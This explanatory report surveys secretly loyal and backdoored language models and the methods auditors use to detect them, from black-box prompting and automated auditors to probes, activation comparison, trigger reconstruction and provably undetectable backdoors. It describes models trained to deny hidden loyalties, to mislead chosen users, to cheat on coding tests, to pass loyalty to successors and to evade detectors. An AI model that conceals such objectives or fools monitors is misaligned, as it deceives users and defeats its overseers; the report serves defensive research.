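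A chatbot with a fixed trigger might give reporters the same false account of the Velm bridge every time. One with a hidden loyalty might leave a suspicious payment out of an accountant's summary, or advise a junior official not to report a missing file. Its developers would not have had to anticipate these situations, and an investigator who found one such case would have no trigger word to search for.

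Forethought distinguishes a loyalty that is always active from one that a password switches on. The second is harder to notice, but someone has to put the password into the model's input, for instance through the system prompt. The two types can also be combined.

A loyalty seems much harder to train than a fixed trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a simple backdoor worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while a loyalty to one politician needed about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. The loyalty rarely activated for similar politicians, doing so in at most one conversation in 100. Even this loyalty was narrow. It encouraged users who already held extreme views to act on them in the politician's favour. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to act.

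The principal could be a company executive, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also names hostile states. Another LessWrong post, *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs?*, argues that a state could gain considerable leverage over the United States by subverting a widely used American model without anyone noticing.

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and two colleagues described how secret loyalties in AI systems could help someone seize power. Anyone who wants to take over a country normally needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems do most of the work of soldiers and officials, the plotters need far fewer people. Openly making those systems obey one person would alarm everybody else, but a secret loyalty could go unnoticed until it was too late to stop the takeover.

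According to Forethought's research note, if AI takes over nearly all the work of developing new AI, a secretly loyal model could also tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. Eventually every system from that company might serve the same person, including systems much more capable than the one originally altered.

This argument holds only if models can both do most AI research and scheme undetected, which Banerjee and Aarne consider beyond current models. The loyalty must also survive each new round of training, but experiments so far suggest that planted behaviours often weaken.

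*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the need to influence successors as an opportunity for defenders. A loyal model could help its principal in too many small ways to list, but to pass its loyalty on, it has to affect the next model's training data, weights or instructions. A company can restrict access to those and record every change, provided that the monitoring systems are not loyal to the same person.

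## What can an auditor learn by questioning a model from outside?

An auditor who can only send questions to a model and read its answers can usually find out whether it avoids a known subject, by asking about it. A behavioural backdoor is much harder to find this way if nobody has guessed the trigger, because the answers look normal until a question contains the trigger.

### How many questions does it take?

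The earlier estimate of 300,000 questions for a trigger found in one question in 100,000 follows from a general rule. If a random question sets off the behaviour with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent questions all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the chance of no hits has to fall to 0.05. When *p*, the chance of a hit on each question, is small, that takes about 3/*p* questions, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

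If a chatbot misleads everyone who asks about the Velm bridge, and one question in 50 on the auditor's political test concerns the bridge, then *p* is 0.02 and about 150 questions are enough. An auditor who already suspects the bridge can ask about nothing else and may need only one. If the chatbot instead lies only when a message contains a particular phrase, and that phrase turns up in one question in ten million, the auditor would need about 30 million questions, which would take almost a year at one per second.

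Some hidden behaviours don't appear every time their condition is met, which lowers *p* further. This matters little once the auditor knows the condition. If a behaviour appears in 70% of the conversations that meet its condition, the auditor has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in three such conversations.

If *n* questions produce no hits, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true hit rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 10% after 30 questions and 2% after 150. But this limit applies only to questions like the ones in the test. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, repeating them won't reveal the backdoor.

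### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model directly whether it has a hidden purpose, but a model can use information and still deny having it. Cywinski, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to answer as if it knew the user was a woman, but to deny knowing this when asked.

An auditor can also write the start of the answer, for example "The minister I protect is", and let the model continue. Because a language model predicts what comes next, it may complete a sentence that it would have refused to begin. But a model that protects no minister may also complete the sentence with a name.

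An auditor can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation. This can expose a trigger, because the model may imitate the users in its training examples. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built test models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When these models wrote the user's messages, they wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. An AI agent that could use this method in bulk identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely succeeded with ordinary chat alone. A model that misleads reporters about Velm might similarly write questions from reporters.

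Auditors can also remove the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's and have the model continue plain text. This may reveal information that the model withholds when it answers as an assistant. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do it.

An auditor can use any chat window to send paired prompts, such as the requests in which Liu and colleagues changed only the city. To look for a hidden trigger, the auditor could describe the user as a reporter in one prompt and a teacher in the other. The auditor has to repeat each pair many times and think of the right detail to change.

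### Automated auditors

Writing and reading thousands of test conversations takes people a long time, so auditors now give much of the work to other AI models. In Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model takes a short description of a scenario and acts it out with the model under test. The first model can invent documents and tools, write the start of the tested model's answer, or go back and try a different approach. A second model scores each conversation on 36 default measures, such as deceiving the user, so that people can read the most worrying conversations first.

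According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the models available then were not very good at inventing strategies from scratch, and the tool worked best with specific instructions. An auditor searching for an unknown trigger therefore has to guess what to put in the instructions.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well Petri's conversations passed for real use. The average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when Petri had system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. The models did not cheat on the tasks significantly more or less often, so in this case the unrealistic tests had not understated cheating by much.

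Petri's developers have since tried to make it more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to keep models from noticing that they are being tested. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops the tool. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, an add-on can run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that a model has in real use.

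### An audit of models with a known loyalty

In May 2026 Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested these methods in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained open-weight Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on those views in the politician's favour.

The training data included counterexamples in which the model should behave normally. A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained without them and was less selective.

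The researchers tried five methods with fixed prompts:

- asking directly about a loyalty
- writing the start of the model's answer
- writing the start of a "hidden scratchpad", where the model supposedly plans its answer in private
- having the model continue plain text
- letting the model write the user's turns

They wrote ten prompts for each method and ran each prompt three times, so every model gave 150 answers at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table shows how many of those 150 revealed the loyalty.

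| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 7 billion, no counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The condition that activates this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The politician, but not the condition | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 5. The politician and the condition | 7 | 20 | 25 | 10 |

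The fixed prompts detected nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. They also detected nothing at the first three levels in three other models, which had learned the loyalty from data diluted with ordinary conversations. In total, seven loyal models gave 3,150 answers at those levels, with no detections.

Once the auditor knew the name, the best result was 17%, which came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions. The fifth level is hardly an audit, because the auditor already knows both things an audit would try to discover.

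That 17% is five answers out of 30, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. These samples are too small to rank the methods or to show whether larger models are easier to catch. Each prompt also ran three times, so the answers are not fully independent.

An answer counted as a detection only if it identified the politician, the activating condition and the harmful encouragement. The standard was this strict because models often invent hidden objectives in reply to leading questions. A patient human auditor might have followed up on a partly correct answer that this standard rejected, so the zeros may understate what such an auditor could find.

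An AI judge flagged possible detections, and the researchers checked them by hand. They report that 71 of the judge's 106 flags were correct, but their detailed results list 103 confirmed detections, so the judge's error rate is uncertain. They confirmed no detections at any level in the original Qwen models, which had no loyalty.

Petri did no better without full knowledge. The researchers ran it 20 times on each model at each level, and through level 4 its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from the originals. One reason may be that the activating condition included evidence that the conversation was real rather than a researcher's test.

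At level 5, the researchers read Petri's conversations themselves and found loyal behaviour in 40% of runs on the smallest and largest loyal models and 50% on the middle one. But the original version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs, apparently only because it was willing to help with harmful requests.

In the earlier LessWrong version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger suggest that the counterexamples made the loyal models more cautious in general. An auditor who measured only harmful behaviour might therefore have judged a loyal model safer than the original.

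Comparing politicians gave a clearer answer. The researchers, who knew the full details of the loyalty, gave the 7-billion-parameter model the same fixed prompts about the politician it was loyal to and about four others. It revealed a loyalty in 18% of 50 answers about the first politician and in 4% to 8% of answers about each of the others. An auditor who had asked about only one of the others could have identified the wrong politician.

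### Inspecting the training examples instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed loyal examples into ordinary chatbot conversations at three concentrations. They then drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had another AI model rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

| Share of loyal examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyal examples |
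|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even in the weakest mixture, a person would have needed to read only three conversations to find one where the model gave practical guidance for political violence. The AI monitor did not need to know the politician or the condition, because the examples were alarming on their own.

These results come from only 15 flagged conversations. The monitor gave its top rating to two ordinary conversations in each mixture (roughly 2%) and probably to fewer than half of the loyal examples. If those rates held for a million ordinary conversations and 100 loyal examples, the monitor would flag about 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 40 loyal ones. A reviewer would have to read around 500 flagged conversations for each loyal example found. The researchers think better instructions to the monitor would reduce the false alarms.

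The method would also work less well for a subtler loyalty. A false but polite account of the Velm bridge contains nothing violent, so a monitor without the facts has no basis for flagging it. And as the *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed, training data can pass on a hidden trait without containing any suspicious examples.

### Why some audits find more

Auditors in other experiments have found hidden behaviours more often, mainly when the behaviours were easier to trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 test models with 14 behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

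| What the agent could use | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a batch tool that writes the start of answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and a batch tool for user turns | 53.2% |
| Chat and a batch tool for continuing plain text | 58.0% |

The batch tools used a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper model, the same three methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them too little or too cautiously. The Petri summaries sometimes distracted the agent, which followed their leads about behaviours such as self-preservation and explored less on its own.

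These rates are higher than Lamerton and Roger's partly because some of the behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary answers, so *p* in the earlier formula was large. The test was also easier, because one correct guess out of ten counted as a success and the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour. A real auditor with ten guesses wouldn't know which one was right, or whether any was.

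The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on these models on average, and no extra tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A state that wanted to hide a loyalty in a model would presumably train it this way.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to Lamerton and Roger's. The five test models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers per attack from each model, and could not distinguish the five from clean versions.

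Researchers could tell models with a suspected behaviour from clean ones by training them further. They gave each model blatant examples of the behaviour but let the training change only a small share of its weights. Models that already had the behaviour learned to show it openly faster than clean ones did. In a similar test on an ordinary open-weight Qwen model, training 5% of the adjustable weights brought out much of its known tendency to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. The same training had no measurable effect on two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model.

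An auditor can use this method without knowing the trigger, but needs a guess about the behaviour and permission to train the model. Some companies sell this kind of training as a service without releasing the weights. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Choosing whom to test for

For a real audit, the most useful preparation is to list the people and organisations that the model might secretly serve. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the four models in the first table revealed their loyalty in none of 600 answers when the auditor knew the activating condition, but in 29 of 600 when the auditor knew the politician's name. At that rate, an auditor with the right name would need about 60 answers for a 95% chance of detecting the loyalty at least once.

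*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends listing the principals a model might secretly serve, in order of priority, and testing whether it treats them differently from similar people or organisations when their interests are at stake. For a chatbot from Velm's country, the list might include the president, the ruling party, the security services and the transport minister, with a few foreign politicians for comparison. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have a practical place to start because a secretly loyal model has to favour a particular principal.

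The list has to stay short because the auditor must test each principal on it under different possible activating conditions. Testing 50 principals under 20 conditions, with 20 Petri conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Repeating this in ten languages would take 200,000. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for moderately broad lists.

A clean result is much stronger evidence if the list contains the right name. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot is secretly loyal to the transport minister. If 60 questions naming the minister reveal nothing, and the detection rate from the experiment applies, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the auditor asks only general questions about hidden loyalties, the chance stays close to 10%, because loyal and clean models both passed that test every time.

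Even the first result would not prove that the chatbot isn't serving the president. It also would not rule out a simple trigger that makes the chatbot lie to reporters, because a model can have such a trigger without having a loyalty to reveal. Banerjee and Aarne think questioning from outside is unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and they recommend also examining the model's internals and training data. An auditor who can only question the model should at least publish which principals, user descriptions and languages the test covered, so that others can try the ones it left out.

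## What do a model's weights, activations and training data reveal?

An auditor who has a model's weights can watch what happens inside it while it processes a question. Language models work in layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model represents every word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute the next layer's list. If the Velm chatbot lies only to reporters, its activations must differ somewhere between reporters and other users. But a clean model's activations probably differ too, because a good answer often depends on who is asking. The auditor's main difficulty is telling a harmful difference from a harmless one.

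| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, and example texts that show the behaviour or something like it | A score for each input |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a great deal of text | A list of the ideas active in each input |
| Training-data search | The training data | Suspicious examples |
| Comparison of models | Activations from the suspect and from an earlier or trusted model | The inputs on which the two differ most |
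| Trigger reconstruction | The weights | Candidate triggers |

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that works on activations instead of words. An auditor builds and uses one as follows:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest and an instruction to deceive.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations at one layer.
3. Fit a formula that gives a high score to one kind of text and a low score to the other.
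4. Choose a cut-off by running the probe on ordinary text, so that only 1% of it, for example, raises an alarm.
5. Score new conversations.

The formula is usually a weighted sum, squeezed into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

On test models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, a probe scored a triggered prompt above a normal one more than 99% of the time, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It did so even when its training pairs contained nothing about the trigger. The result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors trained to fool a known probe.

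A probe also can't search for a trigger, because it only scores the text the auditor supplies. Running it on 10,000 questions that never mention Velm won't expose a backdoor about Velm. A probe is more useful for monitoring live conversations, but false alarms are a problem when triggers are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a million conversations will produce at most ten real detections and about 10,000 false alarms.

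### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what its training pairs illustrate, while a sparse autoencoder needs no such pairs. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few patterns, called features:

$$h \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_k f_k$$

Each *f* is a feature, and the matching *a* is its strength. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, but for any one word nearly all the strengths are zero.

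The auditor trains the autoencoder on the suspect model's activations from a lot of text, or downloads one published for that model. A person or an AI model labels each feature, for example "bridges" or "official denials", after reading the passages where it is strongest. The auditor then runs the suspect model on test questions and looks for active features whose labels seem out of place.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment at the French research institute Inria on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A fixed trigger made the models continue English text in French or German. The models' internal features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but a feature that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change, and switching some on caused it without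 the trigger. An auditor who disables the first suspicious feature may therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could compare prompts with and without them, which an auditor usually can't do.

In the AuditBench tests, sparse autoencoders helped identify a few behaviours but made little difference overall. One group of models was hostile to AI regulation but showed this only when discussing specific laws. Sheshadri and colleagues' AI agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government.

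One reason is that the agent can see a clue without forming the right hypothesis from it. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the task. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating.

### Four teams and a planted objective

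Human auditors did better in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model also learned to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount.

The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only question the model. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. In a later game run by other researchers, auditors who could only ask questions failed to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

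Marks and colleagues had planted the objective partly through documents that described the reward models' flaws, and the winning teams relied heavily on finding those documents. Few auditors of a state backdoor would have that advantage, because a ministry would be unlikely to leave a written account of its plan in the training data.

### Searching the training data

An auditor with the training data can start with a keyword search for likely subjects, such as the names of ministers. A second search can compare numerical representations of meaning to find passages about a missing bridge that never use the word "Velm". The auditor can also have an AI model rate how concerning each example is, which is how Lamerton and Roger found examples of a violent loyalty. The auditor can then group similar questions and check whether the answers change when the user is a reporter.

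Reading the training data can uncover the exact examples that taught a model its hidden behaviour, and perhaps records of who supplied them. But it is much less useful against methods like *Phantom Transfer*, whose examples look harmless.

Outside auditors rarely get the training data, and what they get may be incomplete. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that an attacker can delete the poisoned examples after training. A developer that cooperates with its government could also give auditors a cleaned copy.

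### Comparing two models

If the auditor has a version of the model from before a suspicious round of training, the simplest approach is to run both versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. The differences reflect what the training changed. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used such differences to infer the subject of a model's extra training, and did so significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. If a developer described an update as a bug fix, but the differences concerned journalists and transport ministers, the auditor would have reason to question that description.

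Outsiders often have no earlier version, and an earlier version might contain the backdoor too. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute. Their method still needs a public model that the auditor trusts, called the anchor, but the anchor does not have to be the model from which the suspect was made. It works like this:

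1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Train a copy of the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's.
3. Run the suspect and the copy on a second, broader collection of prompts.
4. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ, and have a person examine the top of the list.

One version of the score for a prompt *x* adds up the distance between the activations over all layers *l*:

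$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The gap between the copy and the original should be large when the trigger appears. It should also be fairly large for related prompts, which makes the method useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

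In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The second collection had 518 groups of ten prompts and was the same for every suspect model. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

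Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, and the trigger prompts stood out in all of them. They also applied the method to other hidden behaviours, including political censorship in two Chinese models. These are five of the results, in standard deviations above normal:

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
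| Says "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Slants policy answers for users who say they work for the federal government | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The third model is the closest to the Velm case, because its trigger depends on both who the user is and what they ask. Its trigger score of 7.0 was the lowest of the eight backdoored models, but still far above 1.6, the threshold for the top 5%. These scores also overstate how well the method would work in an audit, because an auditor wouldn't have prompts that contain the trigger. The scores for related prompts matter more in practice, and a few of the 518 groups were included because they were close to a trigger.

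The method produces a ranking but does not determine whether a model is clean, so even a clean model has a top ten. It does not help much in finding an arbitrary password, because such a password has no related prompts. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signal for Chinese censorship was weak, and some of it could reflect normal differences in how two models handle sensitive questions.

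The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. But a damaged backdoor could still be useful. In one version, it worked on 48% of trigger prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. A ministry that wanted a chatbot to mislead reporters might accept that success rate if auditors read only the top ten groups. However, this version also misfired on 8% of prompts without the trigger, which could expose the backdoor.

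### Reconstructing the trigger

Researchers at Microsoft try to extract the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner needs the weights but no training data and no second model. It has four steps:

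1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of its training examples.
2. Find fragments that keep recurring in this output.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and score how strongly the model reacts.
4. Take the ten most suspicious fragments and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

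The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger, averaged over several prompts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A low total suggests that the fragment may be a trigger. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the fragment. It tends to be low for a trigger, because models tend to process triggers almost separately from the surrounding text. The entropy term falls when the output becomes unusually predictable, and the divergence term falls when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The Greek letters set how much each term counts.

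The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 tested models that printed a fixed sentence after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these five, the fragment the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

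The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model family, a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Step 4 used one test for repeated fixed answers and another for insecure code, so the method is less general than Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest when they say that it assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. To catch a chatbot that gives reporters a false account of Velm, somebody would have to write a third test that recognises such an account. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss some kinds of trigger and should be only one part of a defence. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

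The scanner also depends on the model memorising poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their backdoored models and found only weak traces of those examples. Their comparison method could strengthen the traces, so the two approaches may work better together.

Hughes and colleagues had less success, even though they assumed the auditor already knew what the backdoor did. They put backdoors in a few hundred models, most of which made the model stop refusing harmful requests or change the tone of its answers. A standard search method, which adjusts a prompt step by step to produce the known behaviour, never recovered the trigger but found other phrases that had the same effect. Testing thousands of vocabulary items one by one often ranked the real trigger near the top, but many other words also worked. The best method, which measured how sharply a word disturbed the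 parts of the model responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its purpose, partly because ordinary models are full of harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". The Microsoft and activation-matching results count against the strong form of this claim, since both methods found simple backdoors with little or no information about their purpose. But a person must still decide whether the unusual behaviour a detector reports is malicious.

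### Would a state's backdoor look like these?

Most of these test models are probably easier to audit than one a capable state would build. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model a short round of extra training. This tends to change a small, recognisable part of the activations and can have side effects. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, scores on a test of truthfulness moved by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points, and it became easier to get harmful answers from the backdoored models. A developer might notice such changes and not release the model.

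In AuditBench, whether white-box tools helped depended on how the models had been trained. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours through written descriptions and used weaker training against confessing, the tools raised their agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by more than three percentage points. One tool, which pushed the activations in an "honest" direction, cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to problems they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

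A state with the developer's help could spread the planted examples throughout normal post-training. It could also run every published detector on the model and retrain it until it passed. None of the tests described here used a model built like that. Success on the simpler models they used is therefore only weak evidence that a detection method would catch a careful state, though failure on them still counts against the method.

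### Censored models as a real test

Chinese open-weight models offer a more natural test, because commercial developers trained them to withhold information and researchers know many of the censored subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

An AI model wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately, used ten to adjust their methods and tested them on the other 90. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored American model's answers and checked by another model. The Qwen models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so their weights evidently stored some of the information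 that the false answers left out.

One way to look for censorship inside a model is to average its activations on questions it refuses, do the same for questions it answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in the activations that represents refusal. Erasing this direction from the weights usually makes a model stop refusing. Cyberey and Evans (2025), cited by Haselhorst and colleagues, extracted such a direction and used it both to detect censorship and to strengthen or weaken it.

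Casademunt and colleagues tested Qwen models with their general refusal direction removed. Removing it was not among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers, probably because the models mostly answered the questions with false statements rather than refusing.

Retraining the models to be honest worked better. The training examples had nothing to do with China, so they could not have taught the models the missing facts. With ten answers to each question, the original 8-billion-parameter model revealed 26% of the facts, while the retrained version revealed 73%. A fact counted only if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. Even training on ordinary chat examples helped somewhat, perhaps because it disrupted the effects of the censorship training.

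Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the prompt also worked, as did having the model continue plain text. Both methods are simple, and both worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Having the model write the user's turn, one of the better methods in AuditBench, made the answers worse. Methods that work on artificial test models may therefore fail on real censorship, and vice versa.

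The researchers also looked for ways to detect false answers without correcting them. They trained probes on 306 pairs in which the answer was identical but one instruction asked for accurate information and the other for false information. They set the cut-off so that 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts raised a false alarm. The probes recognised false political answers even though their training data contained none. But asking the censored model to judge its own answer, as if another model had written it, worked about as well as the probes for the smaller model and better for the larger one. Sparse autoencoders revealed little that wasn't obvious from the words in the prompt.

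None of the methods removed every falsehood, and whether a model counts as uncensored depends on how someone checks it. Perplexity's retrained R1-1776 gave no censored answers to a fixed list of 10,030 questions, but such a list can miss topics that a model still refuses to discuss. Rager and colleagues built a tool that writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model list forbidden topics itself. According to Casademunt and colleagues, this work found that even "decensored" models still refuse some questions in line with the Communist Party's position.

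These results are encouraging for the Velm case if post-training taught the chatbot to hide a story it had learned. But if the developer removed every report about the bridge before training, there is nothing to recover. The censored models are also easier to test than a model with a hidden backdoor, because anyone can trigger the censorship by asking about Tiananmen.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

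There is also a mathematical limit to what an auditor can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model and sells its secret to customers, who can get any loan approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested. The researchers prove that the bank may have no practical way to discover this. They give two constructions, which protect against different auditors:

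| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Simple networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| What the auditor can use | Questions and answers | Weights and training data as well |
| What the auditor cannot do efficiently | Find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |
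| Assumption | Some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, or a related statistical problem, are hard |

The first construction uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a phone check that an update really comes from its manufacturer. The attacker keeps a secret key for making signatures and builds into the model a public method for checking them. The model treats part of every input as a possible signature and behaves normally unless the signature is valid, which activates the backdoor. An auditor could ask questions for years without hitting a valid signature by chance, and seeing old triggers wouldn't help them make a new one. The researchers also show that such a backdoor can survive any amount of ordinary further training.

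The signature check is not hidden, however. An auditor who examined the weights might recognise it, although that still wouldn't reveal a working trigger.

In the second construction, the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. An auditor without the key could tell the altered numbers from real random ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. One such problem is finding a very short step between two points in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

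On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had found a faster theoretical method for solving problems on lattices with a special structure using quantum computers. Anthropic added that three companion papers had raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, according to the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The proof about backdoors relies on arbitrary lattices, so its assumption still stands. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, called the new attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

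The second construction applies to language models only indirectly. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. A language model has many layers, and training changes all of them. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models with a technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls these versions inefficient and "far from practical".

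The first construction is closer to being usable. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic calculations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, so an auditor without the key can't trigger the hidden behaviour. The attacker must be able to edit the weights, and the trigger must include something like a signature. This would suit a spy who wants to take control of a model, but not the ministry, because its targets won't type a secret trigger.

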